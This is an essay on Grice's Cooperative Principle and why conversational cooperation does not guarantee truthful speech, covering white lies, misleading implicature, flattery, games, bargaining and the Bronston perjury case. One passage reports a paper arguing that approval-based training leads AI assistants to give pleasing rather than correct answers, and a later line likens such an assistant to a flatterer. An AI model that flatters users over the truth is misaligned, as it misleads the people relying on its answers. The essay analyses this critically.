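# Why conversational cooperation does not guarantee truthful speech

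## Grice's account of cooperation and the argument against relying on it for truth

In the philosophy of language, the Cooperative Principle is the rule that the British philosopher Paul Grice used to explain how people convey more than their words literally mean. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) treated talk as a joint activity, like two people mending a car, in which each expects the other to contribute what the activity requires. He included truthfulness among the requirements of conversation. One might infer that a hearer can rely on a cooperative speaker to tell the truth.

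Teresa tries on a dress she has just bought and asks her husband, Jacobo, whether it looks good on her. He says yes, although he thinks it is ugly and too tight. Linguists put this case to Ecuadorian speakers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) uses it to illustrate the white lie. Jacobo's answer is relevant, clear, brief and probably kindly meant, but he believes it is false. He seems to have cooperated with Teresa if they both take her question as a request for encouragement before going out, but not if they take it as a request for his opinion of how she looks.

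### The principle, the maxims and implicature

Grice began from the observation that conversations are not strings of unconnected remarks. The people in them recognise, at least roughly, a common purpose. A question may fix it at the outset, or it may shift as they talk, and in casual chat it can be very loose. The Cooperative Principle tells a speaker to contribute whatever the accepted purpose requires at that stage, the accepted purpose being the goal that the participants mutually treat as what the conversation is for. Grice then sorted more specific rules, his maxims, into four groups, with names borrowed from Kant:

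- Quantity: be as informative as the current purposes require, and (Grice was less sure of this one) no more informative than that.
- Quality: try to make your contribution true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

The maxims have counterparts outside conversation. Someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not six, and someone who needs sugar for a cake expects to be handed sugar, not salt.

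Grice uses "cooperative" as a technical term that does not mean helpful or nice. Davies (2000), in *Grice's Cooperative Principle*, gives a real example from a departmental party. Somebody asked a newly hired poet what sort of poetry they wrote, and the poet snapped, "Name me six poets." The reply is rude and doesn't answer the question, but the hearer can use the method Grice describes to work out what the poet meant, which is that someone who knows so little about poetry hasn't asked a question that deserves an answer. Neither the poet's rudeness nor Jacobo's pleasantness shows much about whether they are cooperating in Grice's sense.

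In such cases the hearer works out an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without saying it. The hearer finds it by assuming that the speaker cooperates. In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing beside a car that plainly will not move tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol." The passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. He has not said that the garage is open or that it has petrol. But the driver can infer that he thinks it is open, or might be, and has petrol to sell. Otherwise his remark would be irrelevant to someone with an empty tank, and the driver has no reason to think that he has stopped following the maxims. The passer-by knows that the driver can work this out and does nothing to prevent it, so he wants the driver to draw that conclusion, or is at least willing to allow it.

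Now suppose the passer-by knows that the garage shut an hour ago. The driver reasons the same way as before, because he starts from what he presumes about the passer-by, and he presumes the same thing whatever the passer-by intends. He walks round the corner and finds the garage closed, though everything the passer-by told him was true. Grice noted that what a speaker says may be true while the implicature is false, and that a speaker who breaks a maxim "quietly and unostentatiously" is liable to mislead.

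Gunlogson, in *De-Maxim-izing Quality*, argues that Quality is the only maxim a speaker can in practice break without being noticed. Only the speaker has direct access to what he believes, whereas listeners can notice irrelevance and obscurity in the conversation itself. This is convincing for Relation and Manner but seems too strong for Quantity, since the driver cannot tell that the passer-by has withheld the closing time.

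### Truthful, true and informative

A truthful speaker says only what she believes to be true, but she may still be wrong. Sincerity, Marsili writes in *Lying and Insincerity*, "is measured against the mind, not against the world." In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He believes this, but the enemy has none, so he is truthful and his statement is false. A speaker can also say something true while trying to deceive. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his guards that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery, to send them to the wrong place. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, but Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta told the truth by accident, but on most accounts he still lied.

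On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Philosophers now dispute whether that intention is necessary. Marsili reports growing agreement that a lie need not aim to deceive, and holds that it must involve an assertion, the act of putting something forward as true. An actor on stage, for example, says false things without asserting them. Jacobo and Ibbieta lie on either definition.

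A speaker misleads a hearer by leading them to a false belief without saying anything the speaker believes to be false. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. John assumes that her answer is relevant and concludes that she has not seen him.

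A speaker is insincere if she says or implies something she believes to be false, so Jacobo and Mary are both insincere. Mary is also truthful in the same sentence, because truthfulness concerns what a speaker says, and she only implies what she believes to be false. Some speakers assert things without having decided whether they are true. These speakers are not truthful, and they break Grice's maxim about evidence, but it is unclear whether they are insincere. Marsili suggests that insincerity comes in degrees and begins roughly where a speaker leans towards thinking the statement false.

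Writers on AI often define these terms differently. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test for language models, call a model honest when its statements match its beliefs and accurate when its beliefs match the facts, and they complain that most tests of "truthfulness" measure accuracy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football linesman who does his best to report whether a player is offside and sometimes gets it wrong. When he errs, he is honest but not truthful in that paper's terms, whereas in the sense defined above he is truthful but mistaken.

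Informativeness, meaning how much a message lets the receiver learn about the facts, is separate from literal truth. In Grice's example, a man planning a holiday asks where a friend lives, and someone who does not know the town answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is truthful but not much use. Conversely, if Jacobo says "wonderful" about the dresses he likes and a bare "yes" about the ones he dislikes, a wife who knows his habits can infer his opinion from an untruthful answer. *Truth and Deception* (2026) presents an economic model in which the sender faces one cost for lying, judged by the fixed meaning of the words, and another for deceiving, judged by how the receiver will interpret them. In the model, raising the cost of lying pushes the sender towards literal truth and reduces the slant in the messages, but it also adds noise, so the receiver ends up with a less precise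 belief. Raising the cost of deceiving makes messages more informative and more predictably slanted.

### Grice's two remarks on Quality

Grice always thought Quality was more important than the other maxims. He observed that a long-winded speaker earns milder criticism than one who says what he believes to be false. In the 1975 paper he also suggested that the other maxims may "come into operation only on the assumption" that the speaker satisfies the first maxim of Quality, which forbids saying what one believes to be false. He hedged this suggestion heavily and still kept Quality on the list, because it seemed to generate implicatures in much the same way as the other maxims.

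Grice was firmer in the "Retrospective Epilogue" to his collected papers, which appeared in 1989. Quality now seemed to him to separate making a contribution from failing to make one, since an untruthful contribution is, strictly speaking, hardly a contribution at all. He added, in a sentence Gunlogson quotes, that false information is "just not information," rather than a poorer sort of it. Stokke, in *Truthfulness and Gricean Cooperation*, finds in the Epilogue the idea that a speaker who is not aiming at a truthful contribution cannot count as cooperating.

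In 1975 Grice was describing what a hearer has to assume before she can apply the other maxims, and a hearer can assume it wrongly, as Teresa does. In the Epilogue he made a different claim, about what a speaker has to do for an utterance to count as a contribution. There he also switched from "untruthful" to "false" as if they meant the same thing. But George is truthful and his report is false, while Ibbieta lied and still told the guards exactly where to find Gris.

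### The argument

Grice also wanted to know why speakers should observe the principle. Habit was part of his answer, since people learn the practice as children and find it easier to tell the truth than to make things up. He also wanted a reason, and for a time he thought of conversation as a kind of contract, but quarrels and letters did not fit that idea well. He hoped to show that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information, or about influencing others, has an interest in taking part in exchanges that are worthwhile only if people generally keep to the maxims. He was not certain that he could show this. Even if he could, a liar has the same interest, because lies work only on people who expect the truth, and an interest in the general practice does not give the liar a reason to be truthful on a particular occasion.

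The argument against relying on cooperation for truth starts from that gap.

1. What a cooperative speaker owes the conversation depends on its accepted purpose.
2. The accepted purpose need not be the exchange of truths.
3. A speaker may only appear to share the accepted purpose.
4. Where the interests of speaker and hearer diverge, the speaker can gain by being less than truthful.
5. So cooperation alone does not secure truthfulness.

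Premise 1 is close to Grice's own wording. Berstler (2025), in *The Grice Is Right*, reads the Cooperative Principle as ordinary means-end rationality applied to shared goals, so that speakers should take the means to whatever joint ends they have in the exchange. This reading leaves open what those ends are. Grice also supports premise 2. He admitted that he had written the maxims as if the purpose of talk were the most effective exchange of information, and he immediately called this "too narrow" because people also talk to influence and direct one another.

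Grice also supports premise 3. His Epilogue mentions cross-examination, where the common objectives are "apparent rather than real", and Berstler rebuilds the theory of implicature on the assumption that speakers aim to appear cooperative. Grice's two car-menders illustrate premise 4, since they share the aim of getting the car to run, but each may be planning to drive off and leave the other stranded. Mary likewise has an obvious reason to keep John from learning about her date.

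The premises lead to the conclusion in two ways. Premises 1 and 2 describe a speaker who cooperates fully but says what he believes to be false, because the purpose of the conversation does not require truth. Premises 3 and 4 cover conversations whose purpose may well be to exchange truths, but where the speaker has a reason to pretend to cooperate. A hearer who can observe only his outward behaviour may be unable to tell that he is not cooperating. The argument does not imply that most speakers are insincere. When two people really do share the purpose of exchanging truths, the Cooperative Principle requires both to be truthful.

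*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a similar case about AI assistants. Developers commonly train these with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers. According to the paper, this teaches models to satisfy Grice's maxims, but with user satisfaction in place of evidence, so training can favor a pleasing answer over a correct one. This is premise 2 with approval as the purpose. The argument is based on incentives, and experiments are needed to show how far models actually behave this way.

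### Where the objections fall

Premise 1 is open to the objection that cooperation, or speech itself, creates duties of its own. Berstler describes a reading on which the maxims are social norms. On this reading, anyone who accepts the norm of taking up other people's ends owes a true answer to a stranger who asks the way to the station. A similar objection is that truthfulness is a constitutive norm of assertion, a rule that makes assertion the kind of act it is. Such a norm would bind anyone who asserts anything, whatever the conversation is for.

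The objection to premise 2 comes from the Epilogue. If an untruthful utterance is not a contribution, then no accepted purpose can require an untruthful utterance, and Jacobo contributed nothing to his exchange with Teresa. Premise 2 is also false by definition if "cooperation" always means working towards the sharing of truths. Stokke considers this narrow sense alongside a broader one that does not always involve that aim.

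Grice's 1975 remark bears on premise 3. If hearers can apply the other maxims only to a speaker they assume to be truthful, then a speaker who fakes cooperation should become hard to interpret once they realize he is faking, and it matters a good deal whether people draw implicatures from known liars. A critic can object to premise 4 that the gain is smaller than it looks, because lying and deceiving have downsides for the speaker of the kind that *Truth and Deception* models, or because hearers who expect a slant allow for it.

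Davies argues that cooperation is peripheral to Grice's thought, and that his real subject was how rational people work out what a speaker means from the words of a sentence. Someone who agrees with her can accept the argument's premises and conclusion but deny that the conclusion is a criticism of Grice.

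## How the purpose of a conversation decides whether truth is required

Nadia asks her colleague Owen, "Is my draft paper good?" Owen has read it and thinks it is weak. If he says yes, he is insincere, whatever she wanted from him. But he may still be cooperative, depending on why she is asking and whether they both understand the exchange in the same way.

### Deriving truthfulness from a shared end

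Berstler reads the Cooperative Principle as an application of means-end rationality. The most general rule of practical rationality is to take the means to your ends. Some ends are joint, as when two people want to get a sofa up the stairs, so a rational person also takes the means to the ends she shares with others. Applied to talk, the rule is to take the means to whatever joint ends you have in the exchange. Unlike a moral command to cooperate, this rule doesn't oblige people to take up joint projects.

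Truthfulness does not appear in any of these steps. To derive it, we have to add a particular purpose and some facts about how the hearer will respond. Suppose Nadia and Owen's shared purpose is for her to learn from him how good the draft is.

1. Nadia will rely on Owen's answer and take his words at face value.
2. So if he says yes, she will believe that the draft is good.
3. Owen thinks the draft is weak, so by his own lights her new belief would be false.
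4. Giving her a false belief defeats the end they share.
5. So if Owen is rational and really shares that end, he will not say yes.

Similar reasoning yields the part of Quality that requires evidence for what one says. Gunlogson adapts Grice's holiday example. Alice asks where Corinne lives, and Bob, who knows only that it is somewhere in the south of France, answers "In Cannes." His reply is relevant and as precise as Alice could want, but Gunlogson judges it uncooperative even if Corinne happens to live in Cannes. On the means-end reading, this is because a guess that Alice cannot recognize as a guess is a poor way to help her find Corinne. Gunlogson's verdict covers cases in which the hearer wants an informative answer, and the derivation also depends on the hearer wanting one.

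Step 1 matters because if everyone in the department calls weak drafts "good" and strong ones "superb", Owen can inform Nadia that a draft is weak by untruthfully calling it "good". Jacobo could similarly inform a wife who knew his habits. So even when the purpose is to exchange information, means-end rationality requires literal truth only when the hearer takes the words literally.

Suppose instead that Nadia is about to present the paper, and she and Owen want the exchange only to help her get through the presentation calmly. Steps 1 to 3 can still hold, but step 4 fails, because a false belief about the draft does not defeat this purpose and may even promote it. The Cooperative Principle then gives Owen no reason to avoid a false "yes", though morality may still give him one. Grice illustrated Quality by saying that if he needs a spoon, he does not expect a trick spoon made of rubber,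 but two people preparing a practical joke might want the trick spoon.

A true and informative answer can also work against a shared end. In an example of Berstler's, Lucy and Dan are cooking Thanksgiving dinner, and Dan asks where she put the saltshaker. She correctly yells that it is behind him and adds an insult, knowing that this will probably fluster him. He ruins his sauce. Lucy has broken the Cooperative Principle because she undermined the dinner, and she would not have broken it if her rudeness had left the cooking unharmed.

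### Four reasons for asking about a draft

In the first case, reassurance, Nadia presents in ten minutes and cannot change a word, and both she and Owen know that she is asking because she is nervous. A false "yes" is cooperative here if they both take the purpose of the exchange to be steadying her. Owen has other ways to cooperate. He could say, truthfully, that she knows the material better than anyone in the room. He could also imply a good opinion that he does not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature lists maintaining good social relations and misleading without lying among the uses of implicature. Opting out would be harder. Grice notes that a speaker can openly decline to contribute, for instance by saying that his lips are sealed, but Nadia would easily guess why Owen was declining.

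Suppose instead that Nadia has a month to revise and wants to know what to change. Owen would not be cooperating if he falsely said "yes", because she would leave the weak parts as they are. A truthful "no" would be hardly better, since it would not tell her where the problems are. Their shared goal is now a better paper, and information is only a means to it, so a falsehood can sometimes help. If Nadia ignores mild criticism, Owen might call a slow section unreadable to make sure she rewrites it. That would serve their goal if they wanted only a better paper. But most authors also want to know what is wrong with their current draft, and the exaggeration would mislead them about that.

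In the third case the deadline is midnight, and Nadia will submit if Owen thinks the draft is good enough, so a one-word answer tells her all she needs. A false "yes" would be uncooperative because it would lead her to submit a paper that he expects the referees to reject. A "yes" would also be uncooperative if he had only skimmed the draft, for the same reason as Bob's "In Cannes." But if Owen finds the draft weak by his own standards and still thinks it comfortably above the journal's, "yes" is truthful, because her purpose now makes "good" mean good enough for the journal.

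Finally, Owen may misjudge why she is asking. It is again ten minutes before the presentation, and he says yes because he thinks she is nervous. In fact, she has begun to doubt her main result and is deciding whether to withdraw. He means to cooperate and acts rationally given what he believes, but he fails to cooperate because they never both accepted calming her as a purpose. He could also make the opposite mistake and list accurate criticisms when she only wanted to be calmed.

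Some speakers are more to blame for such a mistake than others. *Communicative Context and Normativity* (Ellefson, 2019) contrasts mishearing "store" as "shore", which is probably innocent, with a man misunderstanding a woman's refusal of his sexual advances as consent, which seems a deeper mistake. If nothing in Nadia's manner suggested that she had a decision to make, Owen simply guessed wrong. If he hates giving bad news and so decided that she wanted comfort, he is more to blame. Speakers often have this motive, since the pleasant answer is also the cooperative one under one reading of the question.

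### Reading the maxims as social norms

On the means-end reading, Owen has no cooperative reason to be truthful once the truth no longer serves an end he and Nadia share. Stotts (2024) argues instead that the maxims are social norms grounded in a group's practices of approval and disapproval. On this account, if Owen's colleagues expect one another to say what they really think of drafts, and think less of people who don't, he has a reason to be truthful even ten minutes before the presentation, when the truth serves no shared purpose.

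But a norm that rests on approval holds only where people approve of it, and many people approve of white lies. Stotts counts it as an advantage of the account that it allows the maxims to vary between groups. Expectations also vary within a group. Schwellenbach (2025), in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*, suggests that people may accept an untruthful remark more readily in informal conversation than in a formal meeting, and adds a separate principle of social conformity to Grice's scheme. Green (2017) also considers norms specific to different types of conversation. To show that truthfulness is required whatever the purpose of a conversation, one would need evidence that the group has a stricter norm, which forbids a false answer even when everyone involved would prefer it.

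Berstler also considers a norm of adopting other people's aims. This norm protects someone who asks a stranger the way to the station. It has the opposite effect for Nadia, who wants to hear something encouraging before her presentation. If Owen must adopt her aim, he has a further reason to say yes.

### Games, compliments and bargains

On the British comedy panel show *Would I Lie to You?*, a player tells an improbable story about himself, and the opposing team questions him and guesses whether it is true. A player with a false story is supposed to lie well. If he answered the first question with "I made it up," he would be truthful but would ruin the round. His opponents know he may be lying and have agreed to play on those terms, so deceiving them serves the purpose everyone in the studio accepts.

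The show also tests an argument that reverses the derivation of Quality from the Cooperative Principle. In *Gricean Quality*, Benton argues that Quality cannot get its authority from the principle, because unless the audience presumes that the speaker respects Quality, the other maxims do not operate, and so neither does the principle. In his example, Martin announces that a defendant was innocent. When Jane asks why he thinks so, he replies that he doesn't believe it, but that the man was innocent all the same. Jane cannot tell what to make of this, however relevant or brief Martin has been.

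Schwellenbach disputes that the other maxims depend on truthfulness. Participants in a long ironic exchange stop expecting literal truth but still notice an abrupt change of subject. This does not refute Benton, who counts a speaker as respecting Quality when he breaks it openly to imply something else. The panel show is harder for Benton to explain, because a lying player conceals his lie and his opponents do not presume that he is telling the truth. They still expect relevant and orderly answers, and they draw implicatures. If they ask whether anyone saw him fall into the canal and he says that his wife was on the bridge, they understand him to mean that she saw it, whether or not they believe him. Benton could reply that players in a game assert nothing, so Quality does not apply to them, but that reply depends on what counts as assertion.

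Even where Benton's argument works, it concerns what hearers must presume, and speakers can exploit that presumption. Benton considers a science teacher who tells her class that electrons behave according to the Bohr model, which she knows to be false, because the pupils need the simpler picture before they can follow the accurate one. Benton specifies that it is the audience who must presume truthfulness, and grants that the teacher's false statement can be a cooperative contribution. This fits awkwardly with Benton's earlier claim that a non-figurative contribution that fails Quality thereby fails the Cooperative Principle too. Benton thinks the teacher's excuse is flimsy, because she could have taught the same lesson truthfully by saying "Suppose that Bohr's theory holds." That is a good criticism of her, but it does not show that she was uncooperative.

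Everyday compliments can work like the panel show without anyone being fooled. In another of Berstler's examples, two philosophers meet at a conference. Kaz tells Lucy he admired her latest article, and she says she is really interested in what he has been thinking about. Neither expects the other to believe the compliment, and each knows that the other doesn't. They are showing each other respect, or perhaps signaling that neither will harm the other's career. If Lucy answered that she knows Kaz is pretending but is glad they can talk like this, her sincerity would spoil what they were doing together.

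People who bargain share some goals and conflict over others. Attardo (1997), in *Competition and cooperation*, holds that cooperation underlies even competitive exchanges, and that analyzing them requires asking whether the participants have the same goals and the same amount of information, and how aware they are of this. Suppose the buyer of a used car would pay up to £5,000 and the seller would accept anything above £4,500. Both want a sale. The buyer says that £4,200 is the most he can pay. If the seller believes him and walks away, the lie has prevented the sale they both wanted. If the seller treats the figure as an opening offer, they may still settle at £4,700, even though the buyer lied for his own benefit.

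Suppose the buyer asks whether the car has ever been in an accident. He wants to know what he is buying, and if the seller answers on that understanding, a false "no" is uncooperative. Under Grice's principle, what a speaker should contribute depends on the accepted purpose of the exchange and the stage it has reached, so a single negotiation can require the truth about the car but not about the buyer's price limit.

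### When the hearer never accepted the purpose

Defenders of Grice have a strong reply to this. Suppose Nadia sincerely asks for Owen's opinion. Owen decides that she needs cheering up, so he says yes, and she believes him. His purpose may be kind, but Nadia doesn't share it, and on the means-end reading the Cooperative Principle concerns only shared ends. So he isn't cooperating with her. Calling him cooperative because he is kind would be an example of what Davies calls "cooperation drift", a shift from Grice's sense of the word to the everyday one.

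The objection applies to flattery in general. A flatterer's praise pleases people most when they take it for his real opinion. If Nadia knew that Owen had chosen his answer to please her, it would lose much of its effect. Owen therefore has to hide his actual purpose from her, so it cannot be a purpose that both of them have accepted.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "cooperation" to mean two things. Attardo (1997), in *Locutionary and Perlocutionary Cooperation*, separates cooperation toward linguistic goals, roughly being understood, from cooperation toward goals outside language, such as improving a paper or getting through a presentation. Flatterers and liars cooperate in the linguistic sense, since a lie must be understood to deceive anyone. But a speaker can cooperate in this sense while withholding almost everything the hearer wants. Berstler describes a dishonest cryptocurrency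 mogul giving an interview to a journalist. They take turns speaking and he talks helpfully into her recorder, yet none of this obliges him to answer her question about his bank accounts.

The objection therefore concerns goals outside language, which Attardo notes cannot be determined in advance and must come from the particular exchange. Berstler suggests that a richer theory of joint planning could fill out the means-end reading, citing 1990 work by the philosopher Richmond Thomason. In those terms, two people talking have a common plan, which is what they take themselves to be doing together, and each may also have private plans. The Cooperative Principle applies to the common plan. Owen's plan to cheer Nadia up is part of the common plan only if she shares it.

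Nadia can hope to hear "yes" and still be asking for Owen's opinion, as a patient can hope for good test results and still want the real ones. Telling her what she wants to hear is therefore not enough to make Owen cooperative. If it were, almost any flatterer would cooperate, as would an assistant trained to win users' approval. Grice offers some support for the opposing view when he writes that, in an over-the-wall chat, the common aim is that each party should for the time being identify with the other's "transitory conversational interests." But he is describing an aim that both neighbors have, and they are chatting to pass the time, whereas Nadia is asking for an opinion.

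Another option is to let her considered wish fix the purpose, meaning what she would want on reflection, with the consequences in view. This separates the cases better. Nadia might well prefer to hear "yes" before a presentation that she can no longer change, but almost certainly not before a submission. If considered wishes fixed the purpose, the argument would need only some cases in which people on reflection prefer a comforting falsehood, and there probably are some. But a purpose that she would have accepted is not one that she has accepted, just as a neighbor who would have lent you his ladder has not lent it. Owen would also have to guess what she would want, and his reluctance to give bad news could bias his guess.

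The remaining purpose is one that both would openly acknowledge, and here Owen clearly can cooperate by giving a false "yes." Nadia might say, "I'm on in ten minutes, just tell me it's good," and Owen tells her. People need not announce such a purpose at the time, and sometimes doing so would spoil it, as Lucy's frank reply would spoil the compliments at the conference. It is enough that neither would be surprised to hear the purpose described afterwards. In the flattery case, Nadia would be surprised, and would stop treating Owen's "yes" as evidence about her draft.

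When the speaker and hearer openly share a purpose of this kind, insincerity is usually neither objectionable nor deceptive. If Nadia has told Owen to say that the draft is good, she learns almost nothing about the draft when he says it. He is insincere, but she is not deceived, and any comfort comes from his willingness to support her. However, a hearer can accept the purpose and still be deceived. On the panel show, the opposing team have accepted that a player may lie to them, but they do not know which stories are lies, and they believe some of them. Nadia could make a similar arrangement by asking Owen in advance to praise her work whenever she is about to present it and to give his real opinion at all other times. If she later forgot about a presentation that Owen remembered, and asked him whether her work was good, his false "yes" could deceive her and still follow their agreement.

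The argument from the last section requires only that some conversations have an accepted purpose that permits or requires a false statement. The game and the openly requested reassurance are two such conversations. But they do not show that Owen cooperates when he flatters a colleague who wanted his opinion. The objection is right about him, because he has a purpose of his own and pretends to share hers.

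## How hearers understand speakers they know to be insincere

Owen's flattery works only as long as Nadia does not see through it. Grice suggested in 1975 that the other maxims may operate only if the hearer assumes that the speaker is not saying what he believes to be false. If that is right, a hearer who catches a speaker lying can no longer work out what the speaker implies, and may also stop trusting him.

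Stokke argues that hearers understand known liars all the time. Louise knows that Thelma has been drinking, but Thelma does not realize this. Louise asks whether Thelma is OK to drive, and Thelma replies, "I haven't been drinking." Louise doesn't believe her but still understands that Thelma means to convey that she is OK to drive, which Thelma has not said. The example also works if Louise asks in good faith, without already knowing the answer, and learns the truth because Thelma slurs her reply.

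### Four versions of Grice's claim

Grice's remark is short and hedged, so Stokke tries several ways of making it precise. The simplest is that a hearer takes a speaker to be following the other maxims only if she thinks he is obeying the first maxim of Quality. Irony is a counterexample. In Grice's example, a man whose friend has betrayed his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend" to someone who knows what happened. The listener sees that the speaker doesn't believe what he said and still works out that he means the opposite.

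An ironist breaks the maxim of Quality openly and wants his audience to notice, which Grice called flouting it. Stokke says that a speaker "disregards" a maxim if he breaks it without flouting it. The amended claim is that a hearer takes a speaker to be following the other maxims only if she assumes that he is not disregarding Quality. Stokke finds a suggestion of this kind in Benton. Thelma's lie is a counterexample. She hopes that Louise won't notice it, so she is disregarding Quality, and Louise knows that she is lying. Yet Louise draws the same implicature as she would have if Thelma had been sober and given the same reply, and any follower of Grice would call it an implicature in the sober case.

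A Gricean might object that an implicature is supposed to repair the breach that prompted it. A listener restores an ironist's truthfulness by supposing that he means something he believes. Louise doesn't restore Thelma's truthfulness, since she ends up attributing a second falsehood to her. Stokke replies that Louise is repairing a different breach. Taken literally, a remark about drinking does not answer a question about driving, so Thelma has flouted the maxim of Relation. The question has only two answers, and Thelma would have no apparent reason to mention not drinking if she wanted to convey "no." Louise concludes that she means "yes," which makes the reply relevant.

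A defender of Grice could give up the claim about the maxims and defend only the Cooperative Principle. On this view, a hearer takes a speaker to be cooperating only if she assumes the speaker is not disregarding Quality, so Louise thinks Thelma is trying to be relevant but does not think she is cooperating. Stokke objects that this concedes the main point, because Relation now operates without Quality. He also finds it hard to see how Louise could think Thelma is trying to be relevant without thinking she is trying to contribute what the exchange requires.

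That second objection seems too quick. On the means-end reading of the Cooperative Principle, someone who secretly works against a shared end is not cooperating, however relevant her replies. If the point of the exchange is to find out whether Thelma can drive safely, Louise can coherently regard Thelma as relevant but uncooperative. This does not save Grice's account, because he held that hearers work out implicatures by assuming that the speaker cooperates. If Louise works out the implicature without that assumption, his claim is false too. Adding the point from Grice's Epilogue that an untruthful reply is not a contribution at all does not help either. Stokke calls this question-begging, since the example was meant to test whether hearers treat such replies as contributions.

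Louise can understand what Thelma wants to convey even when Thelma isn't trying to pass for truthful. In Stokke's example of a bald-faced lie, both women know that Thelma has been drinking, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Thelma says "I haven't been drinking" anyway, and Louise understands that she wants to convey that she is OK to drive. This is a counterexample to Stokke's last version, which says that a hearer takes a speaker to be following the other maxims only if she assumes that he intended her to think he was not disregarding Quality. That version does fit Thelma's covert lie, where she wants to pass for truthful.

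The bald-faced case is less secure than the covert one. For Grice, roughly, a speaker means something if she intends her hearer to believe it, partly by recognizing that intention. Stokke uses this account to show that Thelma means that she is OK to drive when she expects Louise to believe her. When she knows that Louise cannot be deceived, she can hardly intend Louise to believe it, so she must be "conveying" it in some other sense, perhaps by putting herself on record. A Gricean could resist the example on these grounds, but the claim he would save is weak, because it requires hearers to assume only that speakers want to be thought truthful, which ordinary liars also want.

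### Whether the hearer needs any assumption about the speaker

Chris Gauker, in a 2001 paper that Stokke discusses, denies that Louise has to think about Thelma's intentions. He argues that hearers draw "situated inferences" from what someone has said, the visible circumstances and their background knowledge. In Grice's petrol example, the driver hears that there is a garage round the corner. He knows that garages are usually open and have petrol, so he can conclude, without considering what the passer-by had in mind, that he can probably fill up there.

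Stokke extends Gauker's account of situated inference to speakers whom the hearer disbelieves. Louise can suppose for the sake of argument that Thelma has not been drinking, and notice that it would follow that she is probably OK to drive, without believing either. But a Gricean can't adopt Gauker's account for insincere speakers alone and keep the rest of the theory. If situated inference explains how Louise understands Thelma when she is lying, it explains equally well how Louise understands her when she is telling the truth, and implicature isn't needed in either case.

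Stokke accepts that hearers often reason as Gauker describes, but points out that Louise also concludes that Thelma wanted to convey she is OK to drive. Facts about alcohol and driving do not establish this conclusion about Thelma's aims. Suppose Louise realizes that Thelma misheard her and thought she was being asked why her face was so red. It would still follow from what Thelma said that she is probably OK to drive, but Louise would no longer think Thelma was telling her so. To think that, Louise needs to assume that Thelma is offering an answer to the question about driving, but she does not need to assume that the answer is true.

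Wayne Davis separates implicature from cooperation more completely. In his example, Karen asks George whether he was with Jennifer last night, and George says that he was out drinking with the guys, but Karen saw him with Jennifer. Davis holds that George has still implied that he was not with Jennifer, because what a speaker implies depends on his intentions and not on what anyone presumes about him. Stokke does not dispute this claim about speakers, but it does not explain how Karen can tell what George intends. Here too, she seems to rely on the assumption that he is answering her question.

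### The Bronston testimony

Courts sometimes have to decide what a speaker has conveyed. *Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) discusses a cross-examination, taken from the legal literature, in which a prosecutor asked a witness named Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. Bronston said no. Asked whether he had ever had one, he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This reply was true but insincere, because it implied that he had never had a Swiss account himself, and he had. He was convicted of perjury, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The Court acknowledged that the answer was misleading but ruled that the prosecutor should have asked a follow-up question.

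Asher and Lascarides use the Bronston case to distinguish two senses of "cooperation". A speaker shows Gricean cooperativity if he adopts the other person's goal for the conversation once he learns it, and tries to achieve it or says why he can't. He shows rhetorical cooperativity if he makes the kind of move one would expect from a fully cooperative speaker, such as responding to a question with something that implies an answer or implies that he doesn't know. Bronston was rhetorically cooperative without adopting the prosecutor's goal of getting a true and informative answer.

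Speakers can also share preferences without cooperating rhetorically. Two friends want to get to the same place, one suggests driving, and the other objects that there is no parking. Asher and Lascarides do not count the objection as rhetorically cooperative, because it rejects the plan. Some speakers neither share the hearer's preferences nor cooperate rhetorically. A reporter asked a senator's spokesman why the senator wouldn't say whether someone else had bought him suits. The spokesman said that the senator had reported every gift he had ever received, and when the reporter pointed out that this wasn't her question, he repeated his answer. He and the reporter cooperated only in sharing the meanings of their words, which Asher and Lascarides call basic cooperativity.

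They then try to derive Bronston's implicature from Gricean principles, which they write as rules that allow exceptions. Sincerity is the rule that speakers normally believe what they say. Competence is the rule that hearers normally come to believe what they think the speaker believes. Strong Cooperativity is the rule that people normally take on the goals that others reveal. The rules work well in an ordinary case, such as when someone asks whether all the students passed and is told that some did. Strong Cooperativity implies that the person replying wants to answer the question. "All of them" would have answered it, so he must have avoided saying that because he did not believe it.

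The derivation breaks down with Bronston. The prosecutor already believed that Bronston had held an account, and people normally know where they have banked. So the prosecutor could not assume that Bronston was trying to give a true answer, and without that assumption he had no reason to treat the remark about the company as an answer. Under these rules, it was no more an answer than a remark about Bronston's height would have been. But the prosecutor and everyone else took him to be saying no. The same thing happens in a version of the Valentino exchange where the man asking is jealous and suspects that he won't get a straight answer. He still takes the remark about mononucleosis as a "no", which is why he would have reason to be angry if he later learned of the date.

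Strong Cooperativity requires more than Grice's principle, which concerns only the purpose both parties accept. Asher and Lascarides anticipate this objection. Mitchell Green argued in 1995 that a speaker should adopt no more of a questioner's aims than the purpose of the conversation requires, and that asking a question makes a complete answer part of that purpose. Asher and Lascarides ask whose purpose this is. If it is only the questioner's, the respondent needs a reason to adopt it, and Bronston had none.

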